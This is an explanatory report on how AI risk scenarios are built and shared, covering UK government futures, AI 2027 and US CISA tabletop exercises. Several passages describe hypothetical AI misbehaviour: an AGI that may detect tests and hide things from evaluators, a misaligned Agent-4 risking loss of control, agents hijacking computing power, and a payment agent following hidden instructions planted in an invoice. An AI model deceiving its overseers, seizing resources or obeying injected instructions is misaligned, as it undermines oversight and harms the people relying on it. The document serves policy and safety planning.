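# Sharing AI risk scenarios among developers, governments and researchers

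## What a risk scenario is and why anyone would share one

A risk scenario is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a specified harm, or how a crisis involving AI could unfold. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can use risk scenarios to decide what to test before they release a model. Governments can use them to prepare for emergencies and write rules, and researchers can use them to work out how a harm might come about. Scenario analysis means working through one or more scenarios to find causes, likelihoods, weak points or responses.

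"Scenario" can refer to quite different kinds of documents, and a person who asks a company to share its scenarios may mean any of them. The differences are easier to see in an invented case where an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, disrupts a country's payment system.

### One case in three forms

A story of a possible future might begin in 2029, with two vendors supplying the AI agents that release payments at most mid-sized banks. Errors have become rare, so the banks have cut the night staff who used to check the agents' work. One Friday, an agent at one bank tries to clear a backlog and sends thousands of payments twice. Wages don't arrive, and nobody can tell ministers which other banks use the same agent.

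A planner reads the story to find the conditions that led to the failure, here the small number of vendors and the missing staff. Varying those two conditions gives four futures (few vendors or many, human checks or none), and the planner can ask which one a country is drifting towards. The planner cannot tell from the story how likely the failure is or which safeguard would have stopped it.

For that, an analyst needs a causal path from a hazard (a source of harm) to the harm itself. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, reserve the term "risk scenario" for this form. A good one, in their account, names the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where a barrier may hold or fail, and the final harm. The payment case then becomes a list:

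1. Hazard: an agent with authority to release payments has learned to clear backlogs fast.
2. Precondition: the bank lets it release small payments without a second approval.
3. Event: a network fault stalls several thousand payments, and the agent sends them again under new reference numbers.
4. First barrier: the bank's filter for duplicates relies mainly on reference numbers and may miss them.
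5. Second barrier: a night operator can suspend the agent, if anyone is at the desk when the alert arrives.
6. Harm: the clearing system shuts the bank out, and 400,000 people get their wages two days late.

People can now test or repair each step. In risk modelling, analysts also attach numbers to the steps. If step 3 had a one-in-ten chance of happening in a year and each of the two barriers failed one time in five, the yearly chance of the harm would be 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or four in a thousand. This calculation holds only if the barriers fail independently, and a bank that cut its engineers and its night staff in the same year may have weakened both barriers.

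The staged crisis starts near the end of the causal path. It is written for a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion in which participants respond, in role, to invented events that unfold in stages. At 16:10 on a Friday, the central bank sees duplicate payments coming from one bank. By 16:50, three more banks report the same problem, while the vendor insists that its agent is working normally. At 18:00, the vendor discovers that switching the agent off would also halt legitimate payments until Monday. At 20:00, a journalist asks whether a foreign state is responsible. After each stage, participants must decide who may order a shutdown and whom to tell. The organisers withhold the cause because people in a real crisis would not know it either.

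The case so far is an accident, but if a criminal group had tricked the agent into sending the payments, the same chain of events would be a threat scenario. A threat scenario is a risk scenario about deliberate misuse that names the kind of actor, the target and the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sketches one in which moderately resourced criminals attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware. They use AI to collect the targets' email addresses, write the malware and draft the phishing messages. Each step then takes less skill and time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often.

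### Where the method comes from

These forms have different origins. Military planners, notably Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation, wrote scenarios of nuclear war in the 1950s, and by the early 1970s the oil company Shell was using stories of possible futures in its business planning. The causal path comes more from engineering. Touzet and colleagues trace its large-scale use to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which combined event trees (diagrams that branch forward from a first failure) with fault trees (diagrams that work back from an accident to its causes). The approach gained credibility after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors interacted in a way that had been hard to predict with older methods.

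Koessler and Schuett (2023), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made an early attempt to bring this experience to AI companies in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. They started from an international standard on risk assessment, looked at practice in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and picked ten of the more than 100 techniques they found. They graded scenario analysis "recommended", the middle of three grades. They gave the top grade to risk taxonomies, risk matrices and the Delphi study, a survey in which experts give estimates, then revise them over several rounds after seeing the group's answers.

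Their procedure begins with a few driving forces, such as regulation or the number of competing companies. The company combines these into several consistent futures, writes a story for each, discusses the risks each one creates, and then plans its response. They also proposed emergency scenarios, including a leaked model and a model that "escapes" onto the internet. They acknowledged that there is little evidence that scenarios written this way come true, and that the result depends heavily on who takes part.

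The two groups of researchers disagree about fault trees and event trees. Koessler and Schuett thought that, on their own, these trees reduce tangled technical, economic and political causes to a linear sequence of yes-or-no events. Touzet and colleagues recommend both, provided that analysts add statistical methods that capture how one step affects another. Both groups seem partly right in the payment case, because a tree suits the six steps inside the bank but would do little to explain why the whole industry cut its night staff.

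### What can pass from one party to another

A scenario has parts, and its owner can hand over some and keep the rest.

| What passes on | In the payment case | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
| The story | Banks lean on two vendors and cut night staff | Very little |
| The causal structure | The chain from the backlog to the late wages, with both barriers | Where the defences are weak |
| The probabilities | How often the agent resends payments in tests, how often each barrier fails | Unpublished test results |
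| The planned responses | Who may switch the agent off, and what the vendor does next | Internal procedures, perhaps release plans |
| The lessons | In an exercise, nobody knew which banks ran the agent | Embarrassing gaps in particular organisations |

The lessons of an exercise are usually shared in an after-action report, a written record of what participants did and what the organisers concluded. Probabilities are hard to assess on their own. A regulator told only "four in a thousand" cannot check the figure, but could still ask about the filter if given the six steps without any figures.

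### What sharing is for

The simplest reason to share risk scenarios is that no one can think of them all alone. Databases of past AI incidents are only a partial remedy. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, many of them depend on voluntary reports, which favour events that drew public attention, and they cannot include accidents that haven't happened yet. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, can also leave scenarios out. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both begun to work with them, but Touzet and colleagues warn that the writer of a safety case looks for the minimum evidence that supports the claim. The result can be persuasive even if nobody has examined some of the ways the system could fail. Outsiders who see the underlying scenarios can check for missing paths to harm.

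Sharing scenarios also exposes differences in how people use terms. In cybersecurity, "threat modelling" means identifying threats to a system. Ziosi and colleagues note that people who work on frontier AI sometimes use it to mean identifying threats that an AI system poses to society. A bank's security team and an AI developer could therefore both report that they had done "threat modelling" for the payment agent without having examined the same threats.

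Scenarios also help developers choose tests. Developers mostly publish measurements of what their models can do, but Touzet and colleagues argue that these scores can inform a risk estimate, not replace one. For example, a high score on an accounting benchmark does not show whether an agent resends stalled payments. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore ask developers to break each scenario into discrete, measurable steps and to design tests and safeguards around them. They also want developers to record the methods, the experts involved and the list of scenarios, and to share that record with "relevant stakeholders", a phrase that does not specify who should receive it.

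Shared scenarios would also make it easier to compare developers. Many now report marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, but Ziosi and colleagues found that they use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the developer's own previous model or a competitor's model. If every new model adds only a little risk to the last one, total risk can climb while each report looks reassuring. Developers who worked through the same six steps from the same starting point would at least be answering the same question.

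The bank, the vendor and the central bank cannot rehearse a joint response to a crisis unless they share the scenario.

The most ambitious use of scenarios is in setting rules. Banking supervisors already set fixed, severe but plausible scenarios, such as a deep recession, and require banks to show that they would survive. Nuclear regulators do much the same with a short list of accidents that every plant must withstand. In both cases, the regulator gives the scenario to the firm. Touzet and colleagues would like some equivalent for the worst AI risks but concede that the method does not yet work for AI. A general-purpose model can behave in too many ways to list completely, models can find ways around safety rules, and nobody can directly test a catastrophe such as loss of control.

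Campos and colleagues suggest a second possible arrangement, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with a limit fixed in advance. One example they give is a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the limit through a democratic process, as the American aviation authority does when it limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

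### What each side knows

These uses require an exchange because no one party can write a good scenario alone. The developer of the payment agent knows how it behaved in unpublished tests and how customers use it. The developer may also be running a more advanced version internally, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about such internal use than about public releases. But the developer probably does not know how long the clearing system can be down before shops run short of cash, or which criminal groups are interested in it. The central bank, the police and the intelligence services are better placed to know that. Touzet and colleagues similarly complain that analyses that start from a model's capabilities often leave out the behaviour of attackers and the particulars of the target.

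Independent researchers have methods for eliciting and combining expert judgement, and they have no product to sell. But many can query a model only from outside, and Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that this kind of testing misses risks.

### Why sharing is not the default

A competitor who reads a detailed scenario about an unreleased model learns what the model can do and where it fails. Outside testing already raises this problem, because deeper access improves assessments but also increases the danger of theft or disclosure. The testers also have their own results to protect. Ziosi and colleagues describe this need for privacy on both sides as largely unexplored.

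Competition law is the obstacle that companies have complained about most openly. It restricts what rivals may agree or tell one another, because exchanging plans can help them collude. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published by Just Security, argues that the law blocks safety work because cautious company lawyers will not let researchers simply call their counterparts elsewhere, and official advice takes months. Its writers belong to an institute that advised on a bill to change the law. In late 2024, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

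Just Security's claim that American companies are not collaborating against distillation (training a new model on the outputs of a rival's) goes too far. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect distillation by April 2026. They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Part of the evidence for Just Security's claim is off-the-record remarks by employees. Testimony from Chris Meserole, who heads the Forum, carries more weight. He said that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

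American enforcers doubt that the companies need an exemption from antitrust law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered a meeting to any developer with a concrete concern, and a predecessor said that the law does not forbid legitimate safety work. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief said that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind required no waiver, as reported in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that safety collaboration may well be lawful, but that the mere perception of legal risk could keep companies away.

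The antitrust risk depends largely on which part of a scenario is shared. In 2014 the same two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they distinguished it from information about prices, output or strategy. A causal path with no product plans in it resembles that technical information. A planned response in which two companies promise to delay their models resembles a restriction of output, which courts may condemn without weighing its benefits. The bill, which senators and representatives from both parties introduced in July 2026, would protect both kinds of cooperation under certain conditions. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays one unnamed source's claim that lawmakers have added it to the annual defence bill. The question was still unsettled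 in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether coordinated delays count as ordinary cooperation or need special protection.

Changing competition law would not remove the other legal worries. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to joint slowdowns, lists trade secrets, how liability is divided and private lawsuits among the risks, and a company that circulates scenarios could plausibly face the same ones. For example, a vendor that had described the duplicate payments in writing two years before they happened would find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen them.

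The last difficulty is that a good threat scenario names the target, the order of the steps and the barrier most likely to fail, all of which an attacker would also want to know. The owner can blur the details or restrict who reads the scenario, but either makes it somewhat less useful to the people who need to act on it. In the payment case, the line about the filter and the new reference numbers is the most useful one for both a bank's engineers and a thief.

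## Scenarios published for everyone: the UK government's futures for 2030 and AI 2027

The easiest way to share a risk scenario is to publish it, and this suits stories of possible futures because they reveal little sensitive information. Two published examples take quite different forms. British officials wrote a set of contrasting futures in 2023, while AI 2027, by a small American research group, tells a single story with specific dates.

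### Five futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) gives scientific advice to British ministers and officials. It first published its scenarios in October 2023, in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) attached that paper to its own *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted the following month. Neither paper was a statement of government policy.

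More than 50 experts contributed. In the acknowledgements, GO-Science thanks seven people from Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The others include academics and officials from the Food Standards Agency and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The acknowledgements do not link anyone to a particular claim, so a reader cannot tell which parts of a scenario came from people who had seen unreleased models.

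The 2023 paper promised a full account of the method "shortly", but that account, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), is dated January 2024 and only came out in April 2025. The team began by listing 27 critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter a great deal for the future of AI and that nobody can predict well. They sorted these into five groups: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and what the public thinks of it, and how far countries cooperate.

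They then gave each group two extreme outcomes for 2030. For access, one extreme has big technology companies running closed systems, and the other has many start-ups and open-source developers, whose models anyone can download and change. Two outcomes for each of five groups give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and dropped combinations that made no sense. A single incompatible pair rules out a quarter of the total, because it appears in 2³ = 8 combinations, one for each way the other three groups can vary. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts then voted, and the team kept five that it considered diverse and interesting enough, without anyone asking which were most likely.

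The five stories, in brief:

- Unpredictable Advanced AI: open-source developers combine several systems into agents that make their own plans. Some users cause accidents and others attack infrastructure, while the agents sometimes hijack data and computing power to finish their tasks.
- AI Disrupts the Workforce: technology companies sell narrow, capable systems that replace people in IT, accounting and transport. Many users consider the systems technically safe, but unemployment and poverty rise.
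- AI "Wild West": a great many moderately capable systems, some from authoritarian states, feed a wave of fraud, voice cloning and espionage that the authorities struggle to contain.
- Advanced AI on a Knife Edge: a company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any mental task. It passes the agreed checks, but evaluators suspect that it may recognise a test and hide things from them.
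- AI Disappoints: progress slows, systems still need close supervision, and investors move on to fusion and quantum computing.

GO-Science also scored each future from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The last column gives each future's nearest equivalent in the new set it published in June 2026.

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Nearest 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
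| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Partly merged into Take-Off |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Transformation Economy |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Open Frontier |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Take-Off |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Slow Burn |

None of the five futures scores above 3 for cooperation between countries, so an official could not use the set to find out how a policy would fare in a cooperative world. This gap is hard to spot from the stories alone. The scores are also fairly subjective. Knife Edge got a 4 for safety even though the evaluators in the story could not tell whether the system was deceiving them, and GO-Science cut that score to 1 when it turned the story into Take-Off.

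### What officials were meant to do with them

The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy of their own and see what changes. They also leave out futures in which things mostly go well, because most of the experts GO-Science consulted thought such a future would need government action. GO-Science recommended three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress-testing, they run one policy through all five futures. In the third exercise, they add an unexpected shock, such as the discovery that a safety rule everyone relied on does not work.

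An official could stress-test a rule that developers must report large training runs, one of the measures that the 2023 paper mentions. In the Knife Edge scenario, the rule works reasonably well, because a big company trained the system and needed vast computing power to do it. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, the rule probably misses the danger altogether, because open-source developers combine systems that need less computing power and may never reach the reporting threshold. In the Wild West, authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models, and a British rule has no force there. The official learns that Britain also needs a rule for open-source systems and some agreement with other countries. GO-Science similarly concluded from its own analysis that laws for highly capable open-source systems may have to cover any developer or user, not just the original creators.

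There is little evidence that departments did this or that it changed anything. In the foreword to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that people across government have used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies. But GO-Science produced those scenarios, and she names no policy that changed as a result. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news report for civil servants, repeats the advice to departments but gives no example of a decision that followed from it.

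The best-documented use of the framework is by the health department, which adapted it to examine how AI might affect health and social care. Its staff assumed AI would be highly capable and asked how well the British system would deploy and govern it. They kept three of the 2026 futures (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off), extended each further into the future, and compared the effects on patients, staff and fairness. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, coded the transcripts and revised the scenarios.

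This is a real use of a published scenario, and the interviews brought in knowledge that GO-Science did not have. But the department dropped both futures in which AI progress slows. It would therefore never test a hospital plan that depends on very capable AI by 2030 against a future in which that AI doesn't arrive. Contrasting futures are supposed to prepare people for that sort of surprise. The published account also describes only the method, not what the department decided.

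### What three years did to the set

For the 2026 update, GO-Science worked with DSIT and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops. Developers were less visible than before. The report thanks only one outside expert from a frontier developer, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and no one from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The team kept the method and most of the uncertainties, but separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. They also added one wholly new future, Augmented Growth, in which countries agree on safety standards and most people keep their jobs. It scores 5 for both security and cooperation, which fills the gap in the first set.

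The update also shows that a set of futures can go out of date. In AI Disappoints, a 2023 scenario, systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks, and only organisations that have overcome practical obstacles use semi-autonomous agents. GO-Science cites measurements by the research group METR showing that, by February 2026, leading models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, succeeding about half the time. Software tasks favour AI, and a 50% success rate is not reliable, but the 2023 scenario clearly set its lower limit too low. GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". It has replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn, a slowdown scenario in which AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

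GO-Science did not present this as a failed prediction, and by its own rules it wasn't one. The team repeatedly says that scenarios are not forecasts and that the real future will mix elements of all five, and it declined to estimate how likely any of them is. Those rules keep officials from relying on one future, but they also make it hard to show that the set as a whole was wrong.

### One story with dates

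AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, mostly month by month. The group wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and supported the story with separate forecasts of computing power, AI progress, security and the goals AI systems might acquire. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

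The main steps are these:

1. In 2025, AI agents are clumsy but useful. OpenBrain builds enormous data centres and concentrates on models that can speed up AI research itself.
2. In 2026, those models start to pay off, and China gathers its leading researchers around DeepCent.
3. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's best models.
4. By March, OpenBrain has AI that programs better than any human. By September it has Agent-4, which makes its research about 50 times faster.
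5. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend. DeepCent is about two months behind.
6. A small committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending they carry on, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other they slow down and build a safer system, which leaves a handful of people with extraordinary power.

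In the exercises, each participant played a company, a government or an AI system and pursued its interests, so the authors could see whether any actor in their story was ignoring an obvious move. The supplementary forecasts let critics challenge an estimate without disputing the whole story.

Because the events in AI 2027 have dates, readers can check its predictions against what happens. In February 2026 its writers graded the predictions for 2025. They put progress on measurable quantities at very roughly 65% of the pace in the story and found most of the qualitative predictions on track. In the story, Agent-4 arrives 29 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take about 45 months (29 ÷ 0.65) and arrive at the end of 2028. This calculation assumes a constant pace, but AI 2027's central claim is that the pace will rise as AI takes over more of the research.

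The grade deserves some credit because few forecasters publish their own misses, but it is a self-assessment and covers the least dramatic year of the story. Progress on coding tests in 2025 is some evidence of when powerful systems may arrive, but very little evidence of whether they will deceive their makers or what a frightened committee would do. When AI 2027 was published, its forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later.

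### Testing a policy against a story

The AI Futures Project now recommends, in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, that anyone who proposes a policy try to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. If they can't, something is probably wrong with the policy, but writing such a scenario is only a minimum test. The project compares it to asking a builder for blueprints and structural calculations before awarding a contract, which weeds out hopeless bids without proving that any of the others is good.

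While writing, the author keeps asking what happens next and whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. These questions can reveal problems with developments that at first seem solid or sensible. For example, the author might ask why a country that was racing a month earlier would not look for a way out of an international safety agreement, or how soon AI will also be able to do the jobs that a retraining programme prepares people for.

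Liability is the most developed example. A liability law would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause, and under strict liability they would pay even if they had not been careless. Suppose Congress passes such a law in 2026 and events otherwise follow AI 2027. The law may well discourage a few risky public releases. By late 2027, however, the dangerous system is Agent-4, which OpenBrain runs only inside the company, so there may be no injured customer who could sue. OpenBrain can either keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down, cripple its own research and let DeepCent take the lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice, because if OpenBrain loses control of Agent-4, there may no longer be any courts to hear the case.

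The result is different if criminals use a public model to attack hospitals. The hospitals survive and sue, and the developer pays. If the expected claims cost more than better safeguards, the developer has a reason to install the safeguards before the next release. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and agrees that liability might be useful as part of a larger package. It objects to people who fear a race towards misaligned AI and still offer liability as the answer.

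The complaint is fair, but the example is less decisive than it looks. It mostly considers how the law would affect the final crisis, when a policy may have an effect earlier. In AI 2027, DeepCent stays close partly because spies stole a model. If the fear of liability claims had led OpenBrain or its insurers to tighten security in 2026, the theft might have failed, and OpenBrain would have faced its choice about Agent-4 with a lead of more than two months. Liability might not have had that effect, but a scenario can show that a policy is irrelevant only if it traces the policy through every step it could change.

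The authors have better evidence from their own work. While drafting a new scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had AI that could outperform human programmers. They then realised that neither side could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it, and this changed their recommendations. This is only one case, and they report it themselves, but it shows how writing out the steps in order can expose a missing one.

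One reader objected to the equilibrium test in a comment on the essay, arguing that governments often fail to follow their incentives. The reader cited American tariffs and export controls that seemed to owe more to ego than to national interest. According to a footnote in the essay, which partly anticipated this objection, actors may be ignorant or fail to coordinate, but the writer should then explain why. The test can therefore still help writers check their reasoning, although it won't help them predict decisions made on a whim.

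### Breadth against testability

The two approaches have opposite weaknesses. A detailed story becomes less likely with every step its writer adds. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the previous ones, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The prose doesn't show how unlikely the sequence is. The AI Futures Project admits that a scenario doesn't show which parts its writers feel sure about, and that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". The group also warns that people tend to overrate the likelihood of events they can easily imagine, including those they have just written about.

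A broad set of scenarios avoids that problem but gives a critic less to challenge. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents another five, which range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion and were also chosen partly for diversity. Such a set can show that a policy relies on a hidden assumption, but it is less useful for working out how a rival would respond, because each scenario stays fixed while an official tests the policy against it. In the reporting example, nobody in the Wild West scenario moves a training run abroad to escape the rule, though somebody probably would in a story written step by step.

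The choice between them therefore depends on what the reader needs. An official who is still deciding which policies to consider needs the breadth of the GO-Science futures. Once there is a specific proposal, a dated story like AI 2027 is more useful, preferably alongside others with different starting points. The AI Futures Project says it wants to write many. GO-Science similarly encourages departments to turn its broad futures into detailed stories for their own fields.

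### Scenarios as advocacy

Anyone who writes a scenario decides what happens in it, including which policy works. Critics can reasonably object that a published scenario is therefore advocacy that looks like analysis. The AI Futures Project is open about its aims. It calls AI 2027 a descriptive forecast, but its next big scenario will show how it thinks the American government should act, and will come with a "policy playbook" arguing for the same recommendations. A story in which a group's own plan works is not an independent test of the plan, though writing it can reveal gaps, as it did with the missing verification technology.

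Officials are subject to this too. A main finding of the 2026 British report is that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention". That may well be true, but the report left new British intervention out of all five scenarios, so they could hardly have shown anything else. The people consulted also had interests. GO-Science noted in 2023 that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial stake in it, and that companies benefit when investors believe their models are powerful. It still had good reason to consult them, because they knew things about the next generation of models that outsiders did not. Nothing published suggests that they skewed the scenarios, but readers have no way to check.

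The AI Futures Project defends detailed scenarios on the grounds that vague arguments are worse. Somebody who calls for "democratic" development of AGI or for beating China in a race may not have worked out what either would involve, and writing a scenario forces them to spell it out. Opponents can then point to the step they find implausible or write a rival scenario. The project thinks even a single page is better than nothing.

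Answering one scenario with a rival works well among specialists. It works less well for a minister who has time for only one story and reads whichever is most gripping, and the essay recommends also giving busy policymakers a short list of ideas. Writing rival stories also takes time and money that some opponents of a policy don't have. The essay suggests a less demanding check for modest policies, in which the reader starts from the future that seems most likely and asks how much the author had to change it before the favoured policy made a difference.

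## The 2024 US exercises on AI security incidents and the playbook they produced

In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the defence of American power grids, banks and other essential services, ran two tabletop exercises in which AI companies and government agencies responded to an invented security incident. Unlike readers of a published scenario, the participants had to make decisions together. CISA then used what it learned to write a playbook for sharing information about real incidents.

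### From exercise to playbook

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership programme with industry, led the first exercise on 13 June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The four-hour exercise involved more than 50 experts. According to CISA, it was the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents.

CISA credits 13 companies by name. Amazon Web Services, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI supply AI systems or the computing and data behind them. Cisco, Cranium, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence sell security products. Government participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the departments of Defense and Justice. Google and Anthropic are not on the list, although CISA also mentions unnamed "other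 leading technology firms".

Scale AI hosted the second exercise in September 2024, and CISA set it in the financial services sector. The organisers used it to test a draft of the playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. This time the players included critical infrastructure operators who were building AI into their own systems and could describe how an incident would affect a bank.

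CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, six days before the Trump administration took office. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and partner countries shaped it by taking part in the two exercises.

### The June scenario

Organisers of tabletop exercises normally keep the scenario private. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reported a week later that CISA had not disclosed what the players had simulated. But the agency did publish the scenario document, so outsiders can see how it built the exercise. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from the body through which American water utilities share security information, describes three modules. Each contains injects (news that the organisers give the players as the crisis unfolds), discussion questions, and the outcomes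 CISA wanted.

In the first module, the players see warning signs. In the second they investigate, and in the third they decide what to tell others. The payment case shows what each stage demands, if a criminal group has tricked the agent into sending payments twice:

1. Warning signs: a few customers complain about duplicate payments, and the agent's activity log looks odd. The bank must decide whether this is a software fault or an attack, and who should look into it.
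2. Investigation: engineers find hidden instructions in an invoice that the agent had read. They don't yet know whether other banks received the same invoice, and the vendor has part of the evidence.
3. Telling others: the bank and the vendor must decide what to give the authorities, other banks and the public, while some of the facts are still uncertain.

New government players enter only in the third module. Real incidents usually develop this way, because the first signs appear on a company's own systems and agencies can't respond to an attack that nobody has told them about. The late entry also serves the purpose of the exercise, because officials who had sat through the investigation would already have known the facts, and the company players would have had nothing to decide about telling them.

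Clayton Romans, a senior JCDC official, told Axios that the scenario explored "threats we are seeing now" and how companies and government could share information about them. He also said that CISA learned whom to contact in each company when something goes wrong with an AI system, and the companies learned whom to contact in government. This benefit is modest but believable, and it doesn't depend on whether the invented attack was realistic.

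There is little evidence for anything more. The participants CISA quotes in its announcements all praise the exercises, and several of them sell products that protect AI systems. CISA's page on the series includes the June scenario but not the September one or an after-action report, so readers can't trace passages in the playbook to problems that came up during the exercises. CISA also assumed in its stated objectives that more sharing would help. Participants could discuss how to share, but they did so without the real risk of losing customers or being sued.

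Lucas makes a related criticism in *Thoughts*, a blog post about the June exercise. He thinks CISA ran the exercise very well and should run more, but that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve as a whole. He would start by asking what each party lacks, because the answer shows what would motivate them to take part. In the payment case, the vendor may badly want to know whether a rival's agent fell for the same invoice, but the rival gains little by answering.

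### What companies pass on, and to whom

In the playbook, CISA asks companies to voluntarily report incidents involving AI systems and vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A checklist helps them decide what to include, such as how they discovered the problem, which systems it affects, what technical traces the attacker left and what they have done about it. For the payment case, a useful report would contain the hidden instructions, the version of the agent that followed them and the fix that stopped it from doing so.

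CISA also sets out what it may do with a report. A central recipient is useful mainly because it can connect reports that mean little on their own. Three banks might each see a few duplicate payments and suspect a fault, but an agency that hears from all three would suspect an attack campaign and could warn a fourth bank.

Companies will be reluctant to report anything if they can't control where it goes next, so the playbook relies on the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels used by security teams around the world. The sender picks a label to say how far the recipient may pass on the information.

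| Label | Who may see the information | What might carry it in the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly | The name of the bank, given to three officials on a call |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The gap in the bank's duplicate filter, before engineers close it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need it | Instructions for suspending the agent, which the vendor's other customers need |
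| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | The pattern of the attack, sent to security teams at all banks |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public warning to check accounts for duplicate payments |

A company can split one incident into several reports with different labels, as in the table, so that many people receive the warning but only a few see the most dangerous details. The labels are a convention and have no legal force of their own, but a recipient who ignores one may lose the sender's trust and perhaps access to future reports.

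Companies can also share without attribution, in which case CISA passes on the information without naming the source. This removes some of the embarrassment. It works less well in a concentrated market. If only two vendors sell payment agents, for example, a technical description of the agent may be enough to identify the vendor. Recipients also have less information for judging how reliable a report is, and they have to send any questions through CISA.

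### The law behind the playbook

The legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency. The act created a voluntary process for sharing "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" (Geltzer, 2025, *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire At The End*). An indicator is information that describes a threat, such as a malware fingerprint or a method of getting past a security control. A defensive measure detects or blocks the threat.

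The protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) address several of the worries that keep companies from sharing scenarios. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) lists an antitrust exemption, confidential treatment for commercial information given to the government, and protection for attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice secret. The act also overrides conflicting state laws and protects companies that follow its rules from liability. *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (Hunton, 2026) notes that it also limits how regulators may use the information these companies share.

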